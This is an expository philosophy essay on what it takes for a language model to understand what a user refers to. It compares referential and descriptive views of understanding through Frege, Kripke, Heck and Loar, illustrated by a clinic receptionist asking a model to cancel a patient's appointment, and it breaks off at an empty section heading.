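# What it takes for a language model to understand what a user means

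## Referents, descriptions and what it is to understand a request

When someone writes to a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that produces text in reply to text, their words refer to people, things and kinds that they think of in a particular way. The model may identify the same people and things even though nothing in it corresponds to the writer's way of thinking of them. Has it then understood the writer? Philosophers of language asked much the same question about human hearers long before language models existed.

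Suppose a clinic receptionist gives instructions to a model that has access to the patient records. A Mr Okafor rang this morning to say he could not come on Thursday, so she types "Cancel Mr Okafor's appointment", thinking of him as the man who rang. The model has no information about the call. It searches the records for the surname, finds a single match, patient 4471, and deletes the Thursday booking.

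The receptionist got what she wanted. Whether the model understood her depends on whether we are asking if it picks out the right man, thinks of him as she does, or knows how she thinks of him. In the story as told, the model picks out the right man but apparently does neither of the other two.

Small changes to the story show more clearly that these are separate questions. If the records hold two Okafors, the model may cancel the wrong one's appointment. If the model can read a log of phone calls, it may represent patient 4471 as this morning's caller, just as the receptionist does, but have no evidence that she is thinking of him that way. As far as it can tell, she may be working down a list of unpaid bills. Or suppose the log shows that the caller was Mr Okafor's brother, and she writes "Cancel Mr Okafor's appointment, he rang this morning". The model now has the evidence it needs to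 work out that she thinks of Mr Okafor as the caller, but also a good reason not to represent him that way itself.

### Referents and ways of thinking

The *referent* of the name "Mr Okafor" is the man it picks out. "The man who rang this morning" and "patient 4471" have the same referent, but they go with different *ways of thinking* of him. The German logician Gottlob Frege made this distinction famous in 1892. His example was "Hesperus", a name for the evening star, and "Phosphorus", a name for the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Anyone can know that Hesperus is Hesperus without looking at the sky, but people had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributed only its referent to a sentence, the two sentences would give a reader the same information, and they don't. Frege concluded that a name also has a *sense*, which is the way it presents its referent;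 "way of thinking" is the plainer term. Similarly, "Mr Okafor is patient 4471" would be news to the receptionist, and the model had to find this out before it could cancel anything.

Some ways of thinking of a referent are easy to put into words as a condition it meets. These are called *descriptions*, such as "the man who rang this morning". Others are harder to put into words. For example, the receptionist may know Mr Okafor by his voice but be unable to say what she recognises about it.

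Views differ on how much a hearer must share with a speaker to understand what the speaker means. On the referential view, the hearer understands if she assigns the right referents and grasps what the speaker said of them. On the descriptive view, she must also think of the referent in a way suitably related to the speaker's, whether or not anyone could put that way of thinking into words. Intermediate views require more than the right referent, for instance that the hearer know what the speaker is talking about or recognise the speaker's intention, but they don't require a matching way of thinking. The sceptical view is that a language model does not understand or mean anything, because it lacks the intentions or the contact with the world that understanding and meaning require.

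### Where swapping names goes wrong

In most sentences, you can replace a name or description with another for the same thing without changing whether the sentence is true. If patient 4471 is the man who rang this morning, and patient 4471 is fifty-two, then the man who rang this morning is fifty-two. After "believes that", the replacement can make a true sentence false. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of Ralph, who has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks he is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, a respected member of the community, whom he does not suspect. Ralph doesn't know that both men are Bernard Ortcutt. So he believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy but does not believe that the man at the beach is one. Quine called the positions in a sentence where such a replacement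 can fail referentially *opaque*.

Another kind of belief report stays true when one name for a person is replaced with another. We can say *of* Ortcutt that Ralph believes him to be a spy, whatever name we use for Ortcutt, because the report relates Ralph to the man himself and leaves open how Ralph thinks of him. But as Quine saw, we must then also say of the same man that Ralph believes him not to be a spy.

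Quine found the same pattern in wishing and striving, which are close to requesting. Someone who wants a sloop may want a particular sloop or, in his phrase, "mere relief from slooplessness". A receptionist who writes "Find Mr Okafor a doctor for Friday" may have one doctor in mind or be content with any. In the cancellation request, it is true of patient 4471 that she wants his appointment cancelled. But if she has never seen that number, it would be odd to report her wish as "that patient 4471's appointment be cancelled".

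### What speakers mean and what they take for granted

A person can mean something other than what her sentence literally means. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but the speaker means it as a request. The philosopher Paul Grice explained *speaker meaning* by intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes three: the speaker intends to produce an effect in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be the hearer's reason for responding. Requiring recognition excludes tricks, such as planting another man's handkerchief at a murder scene. The person who plants it wants the detective to form a belief, but he does not *mean* anything by leaving it there. If the receptionist at the clinic types "Can you take Mr Okafor off Thursday?" and the model replies that it can but does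 nothing, it has answered her literal question and missed the request she meant.

Speakers also rely on the *common ground*, which is what they take their hearers to accept already. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives the example of Alice, who excuses herself from a meeting by saying she has to pick up her sister at the airport. She talks as though her hearers already accepted that she has a sister. In the simplest case, common ground is common belief: everyone in the conversation believes the thing, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes what she *believes* to be common belief, and she can be wrong about it. The receptionist could easily make this mistake. "Mr Okafor" and "the man who rang" are interchangeable to a colleague who overheard the call but not to the model, and nothing in her message would alert her to that.

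Stalnaker lets common ground include things that the parties merely assume, or even pretend, for the conversation. This is useful when one party is a model, because philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs.

### Statements, instructions and claims about one's own beliefs

According to Grice, a speaker who makes a statement intends the hearer to believe something, while a speaker who directs someone's behaviour intends them to do something. These make different demands on the hearer. Suppose the receptionist writes "Mr Okafor can't manage Thursdays". The hearer must understand what would make this true and, if she trusts the receptionist, store it where she will find it again. If she files it under "this morning's caller" and never connects that caller with patient 4471, she will offer him a Thursday next month.

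An instruction has a *compliance condition* (what must happen for it to be carried out) rather than a truth value. In the plain case, Mr Okafor's booking must be cancelled. To cancel it, the hearer needs a way of identifying him that works with her equipment, and the speaker may not have one. If the booking program uses patient numbers, someone has to work out that "the man who rang this morning" is patient 4471. So an instruction may require the hearer to think of the referent in a way that the speaker doesn't. This is hard to reconcile with a simple requirement that speaker and hearer think of the referent in the same way, though a defender of the descriptive view can reply that the hearer needs both ways of thinking and a link between them.

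The case is different again when the receptionist reports her own beliefs. Suppose she writes, "I don't think the man who rang this morning is one of our patients", and the caller is in fact patient 4471. A hearer who replaces her description with the number attributes to her the belief that patient 4471 is not a patient, which she doesn't hold. How she thinks of the caller is part of her claim, so the hearer has to keep her description even when the hearer knows better who he was. A useful assistant would do this and also tell her that the man is a patient.

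### What a model has to go on

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of connected units whose connections carry numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. Engineers first train the network on text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. This produces a program that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. They then train it on examples of prompts with good responses, and on human rankings of its answers, so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. As the model processes a message, a mechanism called attention adjusts the numbers that represent each token according to the tokens around it. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers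 for "it" come to reflect "class". At the clinic, the model can use the receptionist's message, the rest of the conversation, any standing instructions, and any records returned by a search. Its weights also hold information from training, including a good deal about how receptionists write but most likely nothing about this Mr Okafor. The model has no information about the morning's call unless somebody typed it in.

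A language model's training objective does not completely describe what the trained model does. Finding out what it does takes experiments on the model itself. Some people infer from the training that a model only predicts tokens and so cannot understand anything, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

### What tests can show

What an experiment would have to find depends on what understanding is. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, divides accounts of understanding into two main families. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as its representations or algorithms. On *ability-based* accounts, it consists in what the system can do.

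They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the time squared, ignoring air friction, and gets 76% right. A researcher who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP. One who cares about internals will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, and will treat the score as indirect evidence at most. An ability-based account can also favor EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table.

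Chen and colleagues also ask researchers to specify which system they mean. A trained model on its own presumably has no information about patient 4471. The same model connected to the clinic's records, which Chen and colleagues would call an embedded system, can find him. The receptionist is dealing with this larger system.

Whether the model picks out the right man is the easiest thing to test by behaviour, because one can check which booking has gone. A single success shows little, since a program that searches for the surname and takes the first result, as the clinic's LOOK-UP does, will also succeed as long as there is only one Okafor. A better test adds a second Okafor, misspells the name, or refers to him as the father of another patient. Some questions about understanding cannot be settled by either behaviour or internals. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come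 to know a patient called Alex, but would be in exactly the same state if its sessions had been with a different, very similar Alex. If one still wants to say that it understands the Alex it has met and not the other, the difference can only lie in its history. They treat such a history, like conscious experience, as a further requirement that one may add to either kind of account.

Behavioural tests can also provide some evidence of whether the model knows how the receptionist thinks of Mr Okafor. One can ask it what she would say if a colleague asked whether patient 4471 had rung. She spoke to him but doesn't know his number, so the model should predict that she couldn't say. A model that predicts "yes" has wrongly substituted one name for the other. A correct prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. Millière and Buckner stress that performance is only a defeasible guide to competence,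 and the training text may well contain similar puzzles with their answers. Fresh cases and small changes of wording help rule out the possibility that the model is relying on those answers.

It is much harder to test whether the model itself thinks of him as she does, since different ways of thinking can lead to the same cancellation. Researchers may want to examine the model's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some feature off that activity. In work on grammar that Millière and Buckner discuss, probes recover whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and when researchers erase that information, the model gets worse at making its verbs agree. The erasure matters because a probe alone shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers could in principle look for "rang this morning" in the activity that "Mr Okafor"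 sets off, remove it, and see what changes. But Millière and Buckner hold that probing and intervention do not by themselves show that an internal state is *about* anything, in the sense of being able to get it right or wrong. That takes a theory of what the state has the function of representing. A strict ability-based account leaves less to look for, since on that account the model presumably thinks of Mr Okafor as the receptionist does if it would go on to do with his case whatever someone with her way of thinking would do.

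## The referential view: picking out the right thing is enough

On the referential view, the model at the clinic understood the receptionist, because it found the right man and did what she asked with his booking. It doesn't matter that she thinks of him as the man who rang and the model has him down as a number. Onofri, in *Loar’s Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, states the view exactly for simple statements such as "Mr Okafor is fifty-two", before going on to reject it. A hearer who accepts the statement understands it if and only if the belief she forms ascribes the same property to the same object as the belief the speaker expresses. If the receptionist writes "Mr Okafor can't manage Thursdays" and the model comes to believe this of patient 4471, it has understood. (This assumes that the model has something like beliefs.)

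The referential view is a claim about understanding, and it is easily confused with a claim about what names mean. According to the *Millian* theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Stuart Mill, the meaning of a name is its bearer. The two views fit well together, but a philosopher can accept one without the other. Onofri cites Buchanan, who accepts a Millian kind of theory but thinks that understanding takes more than the right referent, and Chalmers, who seems to do the reverse for at least some utterances.

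### How a name reaches its bearer

The case for the view starts with how little people need to know about someone to talk about him. Until about 1970, the usual theory was that a speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties, and the name refers to whatever single thing has most of them, or most of the important ones. If no single thing does, the name doesn't refer. On that theory, the obvious way for a hearer to identify the right referent is to associate roughly the same properties with the name as the speaker does.

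Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, argues that most speakers have no such cluster. They think of Cicero as a famous Roman orator, without supposing that he was the only one. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is a physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, yet still be talking about Feynman when they say "Feynman". Other people's descriptions are circular. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, and when asked which theory that is, they say it is Einstein's.

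A speaker can also have a description that fits the wrong person. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually proved it, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was later given the credit. The cluster theory implies that these people have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks it is plain that they have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. His real example is Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. A description may also fit nobody. Biblical scholars think that Jonah existed, though they don't think a big fish swallowed him.

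Kripke argues that "Gödel" can't mean the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof, because people attribute the proof to Gödel only if they are already referring to him when they say his name. If everyone's reference depended on everyone else's attribution, no one's use of the name would refer to him.

His own picture begins with a baby. The parents name him and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker as if along a chain. A speaker at the far end refers to that man even if she can't say what sets him apart or is wrong about where she heard of him. Suppose she picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the orator, but now thinks she got it from Jones, who, unknown to her, uses it for a German spy. She still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, restates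 the idea in much the same terms, with a kind of baptism at the start and a community that passes the name on.

Kripke calls this "a better picture" and not a theory, and he gives several reasons for caution. Whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears of Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to refer to the emperor. A chain may lead from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to him. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, raises the related problem that a name can change its referent even though the original naming can't change. He answers that people ground a name in its bearer whenever they meet him, and not only at the original naming.

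The clinic's records work in a similar way. Staff opened record 4471 when Mr Okafor registered. Suppose a clerk later pasted another patient's address, date of birth and allergies into it, so most of the entries now fit that patient. It still seems more natural to call it Mr Okafor's record with a lot of mistakes in it, although on a strict cluster theory it would be the other patient's. If a model deleted the Thursday booking in that record, we would naturally say it had cancelled Mr Okafor's appointment. If staff then used the record to treat the other patient for ten years, we might well say it had become that patient's record, roughly as we would expect from Devitt's answer.

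These arguments about what a speaker refers to don't settle what a hearer must do to understand, but they do remove one reason for requiring a shared way of thinking. If descriptions fixed reference, a hearer who shared the speaker's description would be sure to identify the right man. But if something else fixes reference, Onofri remarks, it is hard to explain why the speaker should care how the hearer thinks of the man.

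### Officer Obie and the Hybrid View

We still need to answer Frege's puzzle of how it can be news that Hesperus is Phosphorus. *The Sense of Communication* (Heck 1995) describes a popular position that accepts what Frege says about belief but denies that anything about the meanings of names follows from it. Heck calls this position the *Hybrid View* and thinks it is false, but first makes a careful case for it.

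In Heck's example, Officer Obie believes that Arlo, whom he knows as a musician, dumped some trash off a cliff, and he is anxious to arrest him. At a party, Obie meets Guthrie and doesn't arrest him. The obvious explanation is that Obie doesn't believe that Arlo is Guthrie, since if he did, even wrongly, he would make the arrest. This explanation is just as good if Arlo *is* Guthrie. But Obie presumably does believe that Arlo is Arlo. So believing that Arlo is Arlo must differ from believing that Arlo is Guthrie, even if there is only one man, and the difference is something like two ways of thinking of him.

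Some Millians resist this step. Nathan Salmon, as Heck describes him, holds that when we say that someone believes something, we report only that they believe it in *some* way or other. On this view, if Arlo is Guthrie, "Obie believes that Arlo is Guthrie" is true, however odd it sounds. Heck answers that the problem concerns more than how we report beliefs. Obie let go a man he was anxious to arrest, and our everyday explanation depends on his not believing that Arlo was Guthrie.

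The Hybrid View therefore allows beliefs to involve ways of thinking. But Obie's case shows only that *he* must think of the man in some way, not that others who use the name "Arlo" must think of him in the same way. Heck takes this point from Michael Dummett, who observed that such arguments don't settle whether a sense belongs to the word or only to the psychology of each person who uses it. On the Hybrid View, the sense belongs to the person, and the meaning of the name is just its referent.

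This answers Frege's puzzle without giving names any more meaning. "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" mean the same, but the second can be news to someone because she associates different ways of thinking with the two names, and so forms a different belief on accepting each sentence. Many people will find it hard to accept that the sentences mean the same, and names with no bearer are a further difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if a name contributes only its bearer, then "Atlantis" and "El Dorado" both contribute nothing, yet someone could believe that Atlantis lies west of Gibraltar without believing that El Dorado does. Millians have replies, but the difficulty might come up in a clinic if a typing error had created a record for a patient who doesn't exist and the receptionist asked about him by name.

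On the Hybrid View, a hearer can understand a speaker without thinking of the person named in the same way the speaker does. Suppose Tony tells Alex, "George Orwell wrote *1984*". Tony thinks of Orwell as the author of *Animal Farm*, and Alex thinks of him as the man who wrote about the Spanish Civil War. Alex has understood if she thinks, in effect, "that man who wrote about Spain wrote *1984*; that's what Tony said". She has to think of Orwell in some way to have a belief about him, but any way that picks out the right man is enough. Heck calls this the extensionality of understanding.

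### The argument from true belief

An example from Onofri supports the referential view. A hotel guest glances at a blurred security screen while checking in, fails to recognise himself, and concludes that he is *not* the man in the video. A security guard then sees on the same screen that someone is following the guest, gets the guest's number and texts him "You are in danger." The guest leaves the hotel. The guard thinks of the guest as the man in the video, and the guest does not think of himself that way, but it would be strange to say that he misunderstood the text. Onofri uses the case to argue against theories that require speaker and hearer to think of the referent in similar ways. He doesn't conclude that picking out the right referent is enough, because he thinks a hearer can do that by luck and still fail to understand.

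Heck expects a dispute of this kind to stall, with each side producing examples that the other explains away. It is better to ask why we care whether we understand one another, and then to see what a hearer needs for that purpose. The case that Heck makes for the Hybrid View on this basis goes roughly as follows:

1. We use other people as sources of information. When we accept what someone asserts, we form a belief, and passing on beliefs in this way is a basic purpose of assertion.
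2. We want the beliefs we get from others to be true.
3. If a hearer gets the referent of a name wrong, she may end up with a false belief even though the speaker's was true. So she must get the referent right.
4. If she gets it right, and also gets right what the speaker says of the referent, her belief is true whenever the speaker's is, however each of them thinks of the referent.
5. So, as far as names are concerned, getting the referent right is all that this purpose requires.

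The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Suppose Tony says "Eric Blair wrote *1984*". Eric Blair was Orwell's real name, but Alex may think of Blair quite differently from Tony and may not know that he is Orwell. If they are thinking of the same man, their beliefs are both true if he wrote *1984* and both false if he didn't. The truth of such a belief depends on the man and what he did, so Tony and Alex can think of him differently without one being right and the other wrong.

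A defender of the Hybrid View has to be careful about why the third step holds, even if it may look too obvious to need an argument. She can't say that the hearer must get the referent right in order to know which belief the speaker is expressing, because knowing exactly which belief it is takes more than knowing the referent. Obie's beliefs about Arlo and about Guthrie, for example, differ although they concern one man. She can say instead that a hearer who gets the referent wrong is in danger of picking up false beliefs, which explains why the referent matters without bringing in the speaker's way of thinking.

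To get from here to the meaning of names, Heck considers the beliefs that different people form when they accept a sentence, and asks what those beliefs must have in common if everyone understands the sentence. If the beliefs only need to be about the same thing, and if a name's meaning is whatever the beliefs must have in common because of that name, then the name's meaning is its referent.

The argument doesn't cover sentences with opaque positions, such as the receptionist's report that she doesn't think the man who rang is a patient. Heck sets such sentences aside, and a defender of the referential view can consistently say they need special treatment.

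### Is patient 4471 enough?

On the referential view, picking out the right patient is enough for the model to understand the receptionist's ordinary messages. If the model stores "Mr Okafor can't manage Thursdays" only under 4471, what it has stored is true if what she told it is true. Heck's argument is about statements, but something similar seems to hold for her original request. If the man who rang is patient 4471, "Cancel the appointment of the man who rang" and "Cancel patient 4471's appointment" have the same compliance condition, so a model that cancels the booking under that number has done what she wanted.

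The view still requires the model to think of Mr Okafor in some way, just as Alex had to think of Orwell. The Hybrid View requires this of any hearer. A program that deleted the right booking without representing its owner would have produced the right result without understanding the user. But the requirement is easy to meet. If the model can have beliefs about Mr Okafor at all, it can presumably think of him as "the patient with record 4471".

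This is much of the view's appeal to anyone who wants to say that people and machines understand each other. If understanding required the network's numbers to closely match what the receptionist has in mind when she remembers a voice on the telephone, we might never be able to tell whether the model had understood her.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) give a more principled reason in *Making AI Intelligible*. They use the *externalist* tradition, to which Kripke's picture belongs, to describe how humans and AI systems could understand each other. For an externalist, what someone's words or thoughts are about depends on her surroundings and her community as well as on what goes on inside her, so beings built very differently might share a subject matter and communicate about it. Cappelen and Dever also warn against inferring from a system's obscure internals that its contents must be wildly alien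 to us. That seems right, since the receptionist's neurons are obscure too, and no one concludes from this that she means something strange by "Thursday". A sceptic can still deny that a model's words refer to anyone, but the obscurity of its internals is not a good reason to do so.

How far this supports the referential view depends on a premise in the argument from true belief. The argument shows that a hearer who has the right referent won't acquire a false belief from a speaker's true one merely because she thinks of the referent differently. It shows that she has understood only if we also assume that communication succeeds once it enables her to acquire true beliefs from a speaker who has them. Heck calls this the crucial premise and rejects it, arguing that we want knowledge from one another and that a belief true by luck isn't knowledge.

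## The descriptive view: the hearer must think of the thing in a fitting way

Smith and Jones see a man on the train every morning, and they have just been talking about him. The same man is now giving an interview on television, but neither realises it is him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. They are the same man, so Jones has the right person in mind, yet he seems to have misunderstood what Smith said.

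The example comes from Loar's *The semantics of singular terms* (1976), and philosophers now call any case a *Loar case* if the hearer identifies the right referent by luck and seems not to have understood. On the referential view, Jones did understand, because he came to believe of the man Smith meant exactly what Smith said of him. Onofri shows the problem with this by continuing the conversation. Jones asks how Smith knows, and whether it's from what the man reads on the train. Smith says he was talking about the man in the interview and has no idea what the man on the train does for a living. Jones apologises. Both now think there was a misunderstanding, and if they later learned that there was only ever one man, they would probably say that Jones had been lucky, not that he had understood.

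Jones would have had good reason to interpret Smith as he did if they had spent the evening guessing the jobs of people on the train and Smith didn't point at the screen. Loar concluded that Frege was right that a "manner of presentation", or way of thinking of something, is part of what a speaker communicates. Jones missed that Smith was telling him something about the man as the man on television.

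The same thing could happen at the clinic. Suppose the receptionist and the model are going through the unpaid bills and have reached patient 4471. A man comes to the desk and types his details into the check-in screen. The receptionist doesn't look at them but assumes the model can see them. "He can't come on Thursday," she writes, "so please cancel it." The model has no access to the screen, so it takes "he" to mean the patient whose bill they were discussing and cancels his Thursday booking. The man at the desk happens to be patient 4471, so the model has cancelled the right booking. But if it reported that it had cancelled the appointment of the patient with the unpaid bill, she would say she had meant somebody else.

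### Why true belief is not enough

A defender of the referential view can insist that Jones and the model did understand, and that we hesitate to say so only because confusion is likely to follow. Heck answers that we want knowledge from other people, or at least justified belief, and not just true belief, if only because we can't pursue the truth except by pursuing beliefs we have good reason to hold.

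Heck therefore adopts a principle from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If a speaker says something she knows, and a hearer understands her and accepts what she says, then the hearer comes to know it too, unless something unusual interferes. Understanding puts the hearer in a position to gain this knowledge, whether or not she accepts what the speaker says.

Getting the referent right isn't enough for understanding. Suppose Tony doesn't know that George Orwell is Eric Blair. Alex tells her "Eric Blair is Eric Blair", and in response she somehow comes to believe that George Orwell is Eric Blair. Her belief is true and about the right man, but she can't have learned it from Alex's trivial statement. By Heck's principle, then, she hasn't understood Alex.

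The same difference appears in more ordinary conversations. If Alex knows that George Orwell wrote *1984* and says so, Tony can learn that George Orwell wrote it, but she can't learn that Eric Blair wrote it unless she already knows that Blair is Orwell. Heck calls the task of explaining this difference the *Problem of Content*. A theory of understanding has to explain what a hearer can learn just by understanding a remark, and why that isn't enough for her to learn the other things that are true if the remark is.

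Suppose the receptionist at the clinic adds "He's allergic to penicillin", still meaning the man at the desk, and the same mix-up leads the model to enter the allergy in record 4471. The entry is correct, but a doctor who relied on it would be relying on a coincidence, since the model would have made the same entry whoever was at the desk. This seems a good reason to want the model to do more than pick out the right referent.

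### Same spelling, same causal chain

One might try to repair the referential view by requiring the hearer to form a belief she would express in the speaker's words. That rules out Tony's leap from "Eric Blair is Eric Blair" to a belief about "George Orwell".

Heck answers with another example. Eric Blair loses his memory and checks himself into a hospital. His doctor, Tony, needs something to call him and picks "George Orwell". Alex, who doesn't have Tony's patient in mind, says "George Orwell wrote *1984*". Tony concludes that her patient wrote it and tells her staff so in Alex's exact words. She is right, but only by luck, and her belief isn't justified.

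A defender of the referential view could reply that Tony mixed up two names that sound alike, as one might mix up two people called John Smith. Heck agrees that in a sense they are two names. But they have the same spelling and the same bearer, so the defender needs to find some other difference between them.

Kripke's picture suggests that perhaps two speakers use the same name only if the chains of speakers behind them lead back to the same original naming. Tony named her patient herself, so her "George Orwell" would be a different name from Alex's. Heck thinks this still isn't enough. Some people might pick up the name "George Orwell" in the ordinary way, and a separate tradition of stories about him might grow up among them until nobody realises that the George Orwell of the stories is the novelist. Both uses of the name would go back to one naming and refer to the same man. A single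 speaker might use the name in both ways and think there were two George Orwells. If she heard Alex's remark and applied it to the man in the stories, she would have a true belief but not knowledge. A clinic could end up in much the same position if a software change split one patient's record in two, and staff gradually came to treat the halves as records of two patients with the same name.

One could go further and require the speaker and hearer to belong to the same network of uses. But then one has to explain what makes two networks the same without mentioning what the speakers know or how they think of the man. Heck knows of no such explanation, but admits that a discussion this brief can't rule out every causal account.

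### Knowledge of reference

A simpler response is to look at what the hearer knows instead of trying to distinguish the names. On this proposal, she must *know* what the name refers to. Tony, at the hospital, has the right man in mind but doesn't know that he is the man Alex is talking about. The proposal also fits the ordinary explanation that Tony can't learn about Orwell from remarks about "Eric Blair" because she doesn't know that the name refers to him.

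Heck finds something similar in Frege, who imagined two men using the name "Dr. Gustav Lauben". One knows only when and where Lauben was born, and the other doesn't know this. Frege says that they don't speak the same language as far as this name is concerned, because they refer to the same man without knowing that they do.

Heck accepts that understanding requires at least this much knowledge, and even says that the proposal is what really underlies the Hybrid View. But Heck argues that anyone who accepts the proposal has given up the Hybrid View, for the following reasons:

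1. What someone knows, like what she believes, depends on how she thinks of things. Tony may know that "George Orwell" refers to Orwell without knowing that it refers to Blair.
2. So to understand "George Orwell", a hearer can't think of the man in any way she likes. She must think of him in a way that allows her to know that he is the one the speaker means.
3. The ways that will do for "George Orwell" differ from the ways that will do for "Eric Blair", at least for people who don't know that Orwell is Blair.
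4. So understanding the two names requires different things, although they name the same man.
5. The argument for the Hybrid View took the meaning of a name to be whatever must be common to the beliefs of the people who understand it. By the same reasoning, these two names differ in meaning.

A defender of the Hybrid View can still reject the last step and say that the names have the same meaning even though understanding them requires different things. She would then have to say what, besides the meaning of the name, determines how a hearer must think of the man. Context is the obvious candidate, but Heck is discussing the meaning of a name as used on a particular occasion, which context has already helped to fix. Heck suspects that any remaining disagreement may be merely verbal. That disagreement matters less if we only want to know whether a hearer has understood, since anyone who accepts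 the argument through the fourth step already accepts that having the right referent isn't enough for understanding.

### Exactly the speaker's way, or one that fits

On the strict version of the descriptive view, the hearer must think of the thing in exactly the same way as the speaker, while on the weaker version, the hearer's way of thinking only has to be appropriate to what the speaker said.

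Heck (2002), in *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?*, argues that the strict version can't be right. When Dr Lauben says "I was wounded", he thinks of himself in the first-person way that only he can. His hearers think of him as that man there. If they had to think of him as he does, nobody would understand anyone else's use of "I". The same problem arises with other expressions. Two people can talk without difficulty about a half-empty bottle they see from opposite sides, even if the two sides look so different that someone who saw both might not realise it was one bottle.

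Heck uses an example from John Perry to show that there are limits, though. A building hides the middle of a very long ship, so the bow sticks out on one side and the stern on the other. The speaker points to the bow and says "That ship is an aircraft carrier". Neither she nor her hearer knows that the bow and the stern belong to the same ship. If the hearer is looking at the stern and thinks "*That* ship is an aircraft carrier", her thought is about the right ship, but she can't come to know from what the speaker said that it is true. Heck concludes that the hearer must think of the ship in one of a restricted range of ways to understand, but that no single way is required.

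Neither version requires descriptions. The hearer who looks at the bow can think of the ship as "that ship" without being able to describe it in a way that fits no other ship. Heck's examples mostly use descriptions because they are easy to write down. Because the view doesn't require them, it is more resistant to Kripke's arguments than it may seem. Someone who knows only that Feynman is a physicist has no description that singles him out, but there may still be limits on how she can think of him and still understand a remark about him.

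The weaker version is also consistent with Onofri's example of the hotel guest, who understood the guard's warning although he hadn't recognised himself on the security screen. The guest thinks of himself in the first-person way, which is an appropriate way to take a message addressed to him, and he knows that the message is about him. So the example is a problem for the view that speaker and hearer must think *alike*, but it doesn't seem to be a problem for Heck.

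Onofri also asked why speakers should care how hearers think of the referent if ways of thinking don't fix reference. An example from Heck helps answer this. You are looking for your friend John. I know that he is also called Jack and that you refuse to believe it. I want you to stop looking, so I tell you "John has gone fishing". If I said "Jack has gone fishing", I would be talking about the same man, but you would go on looking. I care a good deal about how you think of him, but you don't have to think of him the way I do.

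In the original story at the clinic, the receptionist used a surname and the model found the only patient who had it. On the strict version, the model didn't understand her, because it didn't think of Mr Okafor as the man who rang. On the weaker version, it probably did understand her, because it had the surname and a list of all the patients. That seems enough for it to know whom she meant, if it can know anything. This reasoning doesn't cover a program that would have taken the first of several Okafors. So the weaker version agrees with the referential view about this case, but they disagree about the man at the desk, where the model found the right patient by mistake.

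The weaker version, however, gives no independent test of which ways of thinking are appropriate. In practice, we have to ask whether a given way of thinking would let the hearer know what the speaker is referring to. Requiring an appropriate way of thinking may then add nothing to requiring that knowledge. Heck also gives up much of Frege's position, including Frege's claim that a hearer must grasp the thought a speaker expresses to understand her.

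### Thinking in a way and thinking about it

Heck points out that even the strict version of the descriptive view doesn't require hearers to know how speakers think of things. Jones doesn't have to know how Smith thinks of the man on television. To understand "Hesperus is a planet", a hearer must think of Hesperus in an appropriate way, perhaps as the evening star. She has to know about the planet, but she needn't have any thoughts about how the speaker thinks of it. In Heck's terms, the way of thinking is the *content* of her understanding and not its *object*. A small child who hears "Mummy's at the door" can understand this perfectly well without ever having considered how her father thinks of her mother.

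So a hearer can think of something in the speaker's way without thinking about that way. Conversely, a language model might represent how a user thinks of something without thinking of it that way itself. It could learn a lot from its training text about how people describe each other and what they are likely to know. Suppose the receptionist writes "The man at the desk is cross about his bill". The model might correctly predict that she would recognise him if he came back in an hour, and that she couldn't tell a colleague his patient number. If nothing connects this information about her to a record, the model represents how she thinks of the man but can't identify which patient he is.

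If the model could understand the user just by thinking of the man at the desk as "whoever she has in mind", understanding would be far too easy, even though that description picks out the right man every time. Heck's discussion of the word "you" suggests what is wrong with it. Suppose someone says "You are a philosopher", and all I know is that this is true if the person he was speaking to, whoever that was, is a philosopher. Any English speaker would know that much. I can't learn anything about the particular person from the sentence, and I can't agree or disagree with it. Similarly, a model that can only think of the man as "whoever she has in mind" can't cancel his appointment, though it can and should ask who he is.

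Sometimes the model should represent the user's way of thinking without adopting it. For example, the receptionist writes that Mr Okafor rang, but the phone log shows that it was his brother. The strict version implies that the model fails to understand her because it is better informed than she is, which is hard to believe. The weaker version allows the model to understand her, and recognising her mistake may even help it to be sure whom she means.

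We can test for the difference by adding to the log that the caller left a new mobile number. A model that had adopted the receptionist's way of thinking would add the number to Mr Okafor's record. If the model only represents her as thinking that way, it should leave his record unchanged but predict that she would want to add the number.

### Must understanding let knowledge through?

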